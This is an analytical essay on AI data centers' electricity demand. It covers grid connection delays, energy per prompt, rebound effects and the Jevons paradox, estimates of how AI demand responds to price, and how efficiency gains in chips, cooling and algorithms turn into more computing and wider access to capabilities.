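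Works in Progress offers a third account, in which the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centers. Grid operators study requests in the order they arrive, so a serious project can wait behind speculative ones. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests submitted since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of other projects. In October 2025, data centers asking to connect to the main Texas grid wanted 143.5 gigawatts, far more than the grid's record demand of 85.9 gigawatts, but many of them will never be built. Texas connects power plants faster than other US grids partly because it lets them start before all the grid upgrades are finished, if they agree to reduce output when lines are full.

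The three accounts agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ostrovsky agrees that grid connections have been a bottleneck, and the main disagreement is over how easily companies can get around it. They have managed so far, with the power capacity of the largest AI data center doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But they have relied heavily on gas, and Ostrovsky estimates that the nonrenewable share of data centers' energy rose from roughly 60 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2026. A ban on on-site gas, unlike a price premium, would therefore remove a method the industry has depended on.

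Even a demand that delayed many sites might not slow AI by the same amount. The IEA lists advanced chips as in short supply. If chips are scarcer than power, a company whose Virginia site is late can install the chips in Texas and lose little computing. A national rule would remove that option, but companies could still build abroad. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay moves the United States from second to fifth among ten countries as a place to build, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

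## When greater efficiency raises total energy use

AI companies answer environmental objections by buying clean power and by pointing out that each task takes less electricity than it used to. These efficiency gains are large, but they also make computing cheaper, and people use more of something when its price falls. If the number of tasks grows faster than the electricity needed for each one shrinks, total electricity use goes up.

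### Energy per prompt and total energy

In 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, less energy than a television uses in nine seconds. According to Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, the median prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as in May 2025. Google still relied on this comparison in 2026, noting that the figure could change with its models and how people use them.

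Other estimates for ordinary chatbot use are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, Fast Company Middle East reports. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, found a median of 0.31 watt-hours. Epoch AI estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

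Meanwhile, Google's data centers used more than 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, almost 39 percent more than the year before, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. The two facts are compatible, because:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

A 33-fold fall in energy per prompt lowers the total energy used by prompts only if their number grows less than 33-fold. Text prompts are also a small part of what Google's data centers do. A billion prompts a day, at 0.24 watt-hours each, would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2 percent of the data centers' total.

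The tasks people give AI also change. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked the 1,138 prompts he gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over eight weeks in 2026. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he estimates that each used about 150 watt-hours, roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one job. A programmer who sent 20 chat prompts a day in 2024, at about 8 watt-hours each, would have used 160 watt-hours a day. A year later, the same 20 prompts would use only 5 watt-hours in total. But if the programmer also began giving an agent two jobs a day, daily use would rise to about 305 watt-hours, nearly twice as much as in 2024.

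Google estimates that its 2025 emissions would have been five times larger without its clean-energy contracts and its investments in efficient hardware and software, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. It arrived at this figure by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. For efficiency, that comparison works only if Google would have done the same amount of computing with less efficient hardware and software. It probably would have done less, because the computing would have cost more.

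### Rebound and backfire

The rebound effect is the part of an expected energy saving that is lost because greater efficiency raises use:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If engineers expect an improvement to save 100 megawatt-hours and it saves 70, the rebound is 30 percent. If energy use doesn't change, the rebound is 100 percent, and if it rises by 20 megawatt-hours, the rebound is 120 percent. A rebound above 100 percent is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

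A direct rebound happens when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper. A software firm that paid for a weekly AI review of its code might start running one after every change. An indirect rebound happens when the firm spends its savings on something else that uses energy, such as flights to a conference. An economy-wide rebound happens when cheaper computing lowers other companies' costs, makes new products possible and speeds up growth.

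Direct rebounds are the easiest to measure. For home heating and cooling, most estimates are between 5 and 40 percent, since people with a better furnace turn up the thermostat only a little. Economy-wide effects are much harder to measure. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how full adoption of AI would change energy use elsewhere in the American economy. Commercial buildings would save about 64 terawatt-hours a year, but factories would use about 370 more and transport about 330 more, largely because lower costs would lead them to produce and ship more. The net increase of roughly 630 terawatt-hours, counting all fuels, is more than three times what US data centers used in 2023.

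That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of about 150 to 1,200 terawatt-hours. Nobody has measured AI's rebound in these industries, so He and colleagues borrowed figures from older research on subjects such as road transport.

### From coal to growth theory

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described backfire in *The Coal Question* in 1865. Many people in Britain worried that the country would run out of coal, and some experts expected better engines to stretch the supply. Jevons wrote that it was a confusion of ideas to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it, and that "the very contrary is the truth." He pointed out that James Watt's steam engine had needed much less coal than Thomas Newcomen's earlier design to do the same work, yet coal consumption had soared. Cheaper steam power had allowed more industries to afford engines.

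Two economists revived the idea after the oil crises of the 1970s. Daniel Khazzoom objected that California's efficiency standards for appliances didn't account for people using appliances more when they cost less to run. Leonard Brookes, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued more broadly that efficiency gains raise energy use across the whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this claim the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and showed that it holds in standard models of economic growth under a wide range of assumptions.

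One simple version of such a model shows why. Companies produce output from capital, labor and energy, and they always spend the same share of their income on energy. It follows that:

energy use = energy's share of income × output ÷ price of energy

An efficiency gain lets the economy produce more from the same inputs, so output rises. If the price of energy stays the same, energy use has to rise too.

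The important assumption is the fixed share, which means that companies readily use energy in place of labor and machines when energy becomes more useful. If they can't make that switch easily, an efficiency gain can reduce energy use even though the economy grows. Saunders thought his results gave analysts reason to take the postulate seriously, but did not prove it.

### The condition for backfire in AI

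For AI computing, the direct rebound depends mainly on electricity's share of the cost of computing (s) and the price elasticity of demand (n), which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose better cooling cuts the electricity needed for each calculation by a small fraction x. Then:

fall in the cost of computing ≈ s × x

rise in the amount of computing ≈ n × s × x

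change in electricity use ≈ −x + (n × s × x) = −x × (1 − s × n)

Engineers who ignored the extra use would have expected a saving of x. The rebound is therefore s × n, and backfire occurs only if s × n is greater than 1.

If electricity makes up 10 percent of the cost of computing (s = 0.1) and the price elasticity of demand for computing is 1.5 (n = 1.5), cutting electricity per calculation by 10 percent lowers the cost of computing by 1 percent, so use rises by 1.5 percent. Electricity use then falls by about 8.5 percent instead of 10, a rebound that cancels 15 percent of the expected saving. Backfire, a rise in total electricity use, would require an elasticity above 10. At the 7 percent cost share in Epoch AI's model of a data center, the elasticity would have to be above 14.

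Now suppose that a better algorithm reduces the calculations needed for each task by 10 percent. The company needs fewer chips, less building space and less electricity, so the whole cost falls by 10 percent and s is effectively 1. Use rises by 15 percent, and electricity use ends up about 5 percent higher. The rebound is 150 percent, which is a backfire.

A new chip usually falls between these cases. The chip in the table uses 10 percent less electricity per calculation and reduces other costs by 5 percent.

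| Improvement | Fall in cost | Effective s | Rebound if n = 0.8 | Rebound if n = 1.5 | Rebound if n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cooling | 1% | 0.1 | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| New chip | 5.5% | 0.55 | 44% | 83% | 165% |
| Better algorithm | 10% | 1 | 80% | 150% | 300% |

When efficiency gains are large, small differences in the elasticity of demand have a large effect on total electricity use. If an algorithm cut the whole cost of a task 33-fold, electricity use for that task would halve at an elasticity of 0.8 and rise almost sixfold at 1.5.

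The derivation covers only the direct rebound. It assumes that the price of electricity stays the same and that companies can get as much power and as many chips as customers will pay for. It also assumes that companies pass their savings on to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by 80 percent but kept the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, the same. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI credited the cut to efficiency improvements made with Sol's help. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes pressure from cheaper Chinese models, so Luna's price may have fallen by more than its cost.

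Finally, the formula assumes that each calculation needs a fixed combination of chips and electricity. In practice a company can substitute one for the other, for example by keeping old, power-hungry chips running for longer. The rebound is then:

s × n + (1 − s) × σ

Here σ measures how easily the company can make the substitution. At σ = 0.2, the rebound from better cooling would be 33 percent instead of 15 percent. In the growth model with fixed shares, σ is 1, which is why energy use rises there even if energy is a small part of costs. Data center owners can't substitute nearly that easily, at least in the short run, because extra power can increase a chip's output only to a limited extent.

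### How demand for AI responds to price

Most evidence on the elasticity comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Several companies often sell the same open-source model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used those differences to estimate how sales respond to price, based on 32,539 daily observations.

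A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is probably too low because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers. When the economists compared companies selling the same model, the estimate rose to 1.08. Controlling for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity brought it to 1.11, with an error range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

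An elasticity of 1.11 would be just enough for an algorithmic gain to backfire, but this figure includes customers who switched sellers, which doesn't add to total use. Some switched without choosing to, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

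OpenAI's discounts in 2026 were closer to an experiment. For most of the period from July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers paid 90 percent less for Luna and 60 percent less for Terra, the mid-range model. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Use of Sol, which came out the same day as the other two but was not discounted, rose only 11 percent. These changes imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

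Here too, customers were switching between products. The two models' share of all tokens on the site rose by 7.1 percentage points, and rival companies lost 5.3 points. Because shares always add up to 100 percent, those losses don't show how much of the two models' growth was new use. Rivals' total use rose slightly, which suggests that some of the growth was new. OpenRouter earns a percentage of what customers spend, so it has an interest in the idea that cheaper AI leads to more spending.

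Over a longer period, use has grown far more than the short-run estimates would predict. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, the price would fall roughly 25-fold from February 2024 to October 2026. Over the same period, OpenRouter's traffic grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion. If lower prices had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 3.

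The true figure is almost certainly lower, because OpenRouter became more popular and AI models in 2026 could do work that was unavailable at any price in early 2024. Customers also used much of the improvement to get better models instead of lower bills. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025.

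*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic (an elasticity below 1). But it also reports that when some models became very cheap and fast, people used them for so many more tasks that total use rose sharply.

Even an elasticity of 3 would be far too low for better cooling to raise total energy use. It is plausible but unproven that better algorithms would raise it, because short-run estimates of the elasticity are close to the threshold and the long-run elasticity could be well above it.

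### Computing and energy from 2010 to 2018

Greater efficiency does not always raise total energy use. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the amount of computing in the world's data centers grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent, to 205 terawatt-hours. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues cite these figures in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) and attribute the stability to better hardware and software, and to demand slowing as each new service matured.

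The energy needed for each unit of computing fell by about 84 percent. The size of the rebound depends on how much computing would have grown without that improvement, which nobody can observe:

| Growth in computing without the efficiency gains | Rebound |
|---|---|
| None | 107% |
| Threefold | 23% |
| 6.5-fold, as actually happened | 0% |

The first case is technically a backfire, but that result is hard to believe because smartphones and streaming video spread rapidly in those years, and people would have wanted more computing even if servers had not improved. The rebound was therefore probably well below 100 percent.

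Energy use has since grown much faster. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to He and colleagues, and 485 in 2025. The methods behind these estimates differ from Masanet's, but the figures suggest that consumption doubled in the six years after 2018. The increase began earlier at some large companies. Sharma (2024) reports in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* that Google's data centers used 3.7 times as much energy in 2022 as in 2016. Part of that increase came from work that had moved from smaller, less efficient server rooms, so Google's use could grow quickly while the world's barely changed.

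Google got six times as much computing from each unit of electricity in 2024 as in 2019, according to SDG News' *Google’s 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand*. Its electricity use still rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, based on figures from Axios. If the sixfold gain applies to all its data centers, its computing grew about 15-fold.

Sharma offers an explanation that doesn't require prices to fall. Efficiency raises a cloud company's revenue, the company invests the money in more data centers, and the larger system uses more energy. His model predicts that energy use will be proportional to all the revenue a company has ever earned, and data from Google and Meta for 2016 to 2022 fit the prediction well. The fit is weak evidence, though, because two quantities that both grow steadily will often look proportional whatever the cause.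 The mechanism is still plausible, and it means a company can cause a rebound even when it keeps the savings instead of cutting prices.

### Whether efficiency can limit AI's energy use

Rising energy use is not enough to prove the Jevons paradox, though critics of AI often treat it as proof. Google's electricity use could have risen even faster with less efficient chips, in which case efficiency saved energy. Demand can also stop growing as a product gets cheaper. Farming became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, but people could eat only so much, and the main result was fewer farmers. Even when greater efficiency does raise total energy use, it still has value because people get more of something they want.

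Wiesner and colleagues accept that demand for computing used to level off, but they think AI models that reason step by step have removed the limit. A person can watch only so many hours of video, whereas a reasoning model can use extra computing to check its work, explore more solutions or generate its own training data. They argue that demand has no natural limit as long as more computing produces better results. They expect companies to reinvest even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency.

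They also argue that the easy improvements are over. The best data centers have a PUE of around 1.1, so eliminating all the remaining overhead would save only about 9 percent of their electricity. They believe chips are approaching physical limits too, but there is little sign of this yet, since Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year.

Evidence from OpenRouter suggests that demand levels off for some uses and not others. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks as customers move to newer models. In translation, a leading model's share doesn't decline, presumably because the older model is good enough. Efficiency gains in translation may therefore mostly save energy, as with streaming video. But programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by use, and the argument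 of Wiesner and colleagues looks strong there. That doesn't mean demand is unlimited, since customers who want better results aren't necessarily willing to pay any price for them.

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) also argue that more efficient algorithms are not enough. They want companies to assess a model's wider environmental effects before releasing it or deploying it on a large scale. Such an assessment would not limit energy use unless regulators acted on it.

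Wiesner and colleagues propose caps and taxes, which would limit energy use more directly. A tax would have to be very high to stop energy use from growing, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. If electricity makes up 10 percent of that cost and the elasticity of demand for computing is 1.5, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would reduce computing by only about 13 percent, although it would also encourage companies to buy more efficient chips. A cap on electricity use would prevent a backfire at any elasticity.

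## How efficiency turns into more AI computing

A cap on electricity would stop energy use from rising, but data centers could still do more computing under it by becoming more efficient. The same applies to a data center whose grid connection can't deliver any more power. When its cooling or chips improve, it keeps drawing the same amount of electricity and does more computing with it.

### A one-gigawatt site

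The computing a site can do depends on how much power reaches the computers and how much they do with it:

power for computers = total power ÷ PUE

computing = power for computers × calculations per unit of energy

Suppose a data center can draw 1,000 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.4, as an older building might. Its owner installs better cooling, which lowers the PUE to 1.1:

Before: 1,000 ÷ 1.4 = 714 megawatts for computers

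After: 1,000 ÷ 1.1 = 909 megawatts for computers

The owner can now run 27 percent more computers. If the owner also switches to chips that do 40 percent more calculations per unit of energy, computing rises 78 percent above its original level (1.27 × 1.4 = 1.78).

At full power, the site uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year both before and after these changes. If gas plants supply that electricity, they emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in both cases. The company could truthfully report that its emissions per calculation had fallen by 44 percent, even though people living near the gas plants would breathe as much exhaust as before.

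Better cooling can save little more energy, since the best data centers already have a PUE of about 1.1. Rottenberg and colleagues list the PUE of the data centers that trained four large language models of the early 2020s. Three were between 1.08 and 1.1, and the fourth was 1.2. A new AI site will therefore rarely start with a PUE as high as 1.4.

Chips have much more room to improve. If their energy efficiency rises 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an owner who replaced every chip after five years would get about 5.4 times as much computing from the same power. An older estimate, reproduced by the electronics site ALLPCB, is that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles every three years, or rises about 26 percent a year, which would give the owner about 3.2 times as much.

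OpenAI tripled its data center power in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing grew about fourfold each year because its hardware also became more efficient. After two years, it had roughly 16 times as much computing on nine times the power.

Chip buyers have started to compare products by how much they can do with a given amount of power. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks AI systems by how many agents they can run at once per megawatt, because it sees available power as a growing limit on AI capacity.

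### Gains from buildings, chips and algorithms

Some improvements make it cheaper to train a model, some make it cheaper to run one, and some do both.

| Source of gain | Training | Running models | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and buildings | Slightly cheaper | Slightly cheaper | Little change at the best sites, with PUE near 1.1 |
| Chips | Cheaper | Cheaper, often by more | About 40 percent more calculations per unit of energy and 49 percent more performance per dollar each year |
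| Training algorithms | Cheaper | Cheaper only if the resulting model is smaller | Computing needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022 |
| Software for running models | Cheaper for models that learn by practice | Cheaper | A 1.6- to 2-fold gain from one technique |

The 49 percent figure comes from Epoch AI and covers the period since 2023. The gains were uneven, with performance per dollar barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as companies moved their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

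The image-recognition rate amounts to a 2.5-fold gain each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this rate and an example from language models. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price.

Newer chips can improve how well models run by much more than their calculating speed suggests, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read them once. With few users, the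 circuits that do the calculations are idle for most of that time.

Faster memory shortens the wait for a model's parameters to be read. Software can also use that waiting time. One technique is to serve hundreds of users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each user. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. At a site with a fixed power supply, that increases output more than cutting the PUE from 1.4 to 1.1.

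Software like this now lowers some training costs too. Reasoning models learn partly by attempting problems many times and getting feedback on the results, so a developer has to run the model to train it.

These gains, along with smaller models and price competition, have lowered what customers pay. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that no earlier transformative technology became cheaper so quickly.

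Manufacturers' figures need more caution. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 on Artificial Analysis' benchmark. On a different benchmark, it reports up to 15 times the output per megawatt with the same AI model and up to 80 times with a larger one. These are a seller's best cases and vary too much to give a general rate.

### Wider access and a more advanced frontier

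Pilz and colleagues argue that efficiency affects AI capability in two ways at once. Their model follows a developer's money through to the finished system:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the amount the developer spends on computing for training, f_h converts that money into calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance, p. Better or cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lets a developer reach a given performance with less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount gets higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

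Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's result would imply. A leading developer spends $1 billion on each training run, a smaller one spends $100 million, and a new capability initially costs $1 billion to reach.

| Year | Cost of reaching the capability | Leader's budget, at year-0 efficiency | Smaller developer's budget, at year-0 efficiency |
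|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | $100 billion | $10 billion |

The smaller developer gets the capability in year 2. By then the leader can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, and has probably found capabilities that nobody else can reach yet. By year 4, a university with $10 million could train a model with the original capability.

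The leader keeps its advantage only while better performance is still useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further gains are worth almost nothing and competitors can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Even near a ceiling, a tiny advantage can be valuable in direct competition, such as financial trading.

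The argument matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design a biological weapon. Large developers are likely to discover these capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before many others can reproduce them. Greater efficiency shortens that time. Large developers could use their stronger models for defense, which may work well in cybersecurity, but Pilz and colleagues doubt it would work as well in biology.

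### Evidence from 2026

The best AI models have improved. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best.

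Most of the growth in computing used to train leading AI models came from higher spending, and the rest came from efficiency. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and the computing used has grown fivefold, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected leading developers' rising budgets to widen their lead, which efficiency alone would leave unchanged.

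The evidence on access also broadly supports the theory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. In one controlled test, Epoch AI's researchers had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six of them without human help, for about $1,000 each.

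This is imperfect evidence for the access effect, which concerns the cost of training a model. The companies that train the best open-weight models have large budgets. Someone who downloads GLM 5.3 benefits mainly because its developer chose to release it, although efficiency probably helped that developer keep up with richer rivals.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore support about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier. Li attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow. Agents benefit especially from faster memory because they work with long documents and files of code.

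Since AI data centers' electricity use grew by only about 50 percent in 2025, agent capacity per unit of electricity may have roughly tripled in a year. This estimate is rough because the capacity and electricity figures cover different periods, and companies had not yet installed all the chips Li counted.

### When efficiency adds little computing

Efficiency adds the most computing where power is the scarcest resource, and has a different effect where something else is scarcer. The table shows what happens when the one-gigawatt site cuts its PUE from 1.4 to 1.1.

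| What limits the company | Change in computing | Change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +27 percent | None |
| Chips | None | −21 percent |
| Money | About +2 percent | About −20 percent |
| Data or demand | None | −21 percent |

A company that can't get more chips can't fill the space that better cooling creates, so it runs the same computers and draws 786 megawatts instead of 1,000. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, report that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, is holding back production. If chips are the limit worldwide, any extra chips one site installs would have to come from another. Total computing would stay the same, and efficiency would reduce the pressure to build because the industry would need fewer or smaller sites.

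That applies much more to better cooling than to better chips or software. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, increased its shipments by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Software that serves more users per chip also adds capacity without new memory.

For a company limited by money, better cooling saves only part of an already small electricity bill. Under Epoch AI's cost model, this site would save about $155 million of its $8.6 billion in yearly costs, which could pay for about 2 percent more computing. If power were scarce instead, the company would want to use the extra 195 megawatts for more computers, but that would cost around $1.5 billion a year. Without that money, it would leave some of the power unused.

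A shortage of data could limit training. Pilz and colleagues cited a 2022 forecast that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026. A developer with no more useful data could use a better algorithm to train the same model with less electricity. But a shortage of text does not seem to have stopped training runs from growing, and reasoning models can generate and check some of their own training material.

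A lack of demand for AI looks even less likely to hold computing back. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mostly on the length of the requests. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily handle short requests, but there may already have been too few for the long requests that agents make. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold.

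The demand figures are rough, and efficiency itself caused some of the growth by making tokens cheaper. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in an interview covered by 张's Chinese-language report *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* that a newer model may finish a task with a quarter of the tokens. After an upgrade, his firm's spending on AI falls for a week, then jumps as employees discover that the model can do things the old one couldn't. One firm's experience proves little, especially when the firm studies AI for a living, but it fits the larger trend.

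A binding cap on total energy would put the whole industry in the position of the one-gigawatt site. Companies would have more reason to pursue efficiency because it would become the main way to add computing. Computing would keep growing unless regulators lowered the cap each year as chips improved. Even then, better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same computing.

### Asking companies for greater efficiency

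Companies that are short of power already have a strong reason to improve their efficiency. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100-megawatt data center at about $10 billion over its life, so room for another 195 megawatts of computers is probably worth far more than the cost of better cooling. An environmental campaign that asks for efficiency may therefore win changes the company would have made anyway, just as a buyer may sign a contract for a solar farm that was already going to be built.

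If the campaign did push a power-limited company further than it would have gone alone, that site would do more computing and pollute no less. People who want AI built faster should welcome that, and people who want it slowed should not support the demand. People who want cleaner AI would benefit less directly. Each tonne of carbon dioxide would yield more computing, but total emissions would fall only if the extra computing replaced work that a dirtier or less efficient data center would have done.

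A PUE target is a particularly weak demand, because a site can meet it while running old, inefficient chips. The target could also push companies back toward evaporating water for cooling.

Campaigners who want lower energy use could ask for a permit that lowers the site's maximum draw as its efficiency improves. If its PUE fell from 1.4 to 1.1, the limit would drop from 1,000 megawatts to 786. The company could keep all its existing computing, and 214 megawatts would be freed for the grid. Another data center might then use that power, so the rule would lower total use only if it covered the whole region. The company could also install better chips and do 40 percent more computing within the lower limit.
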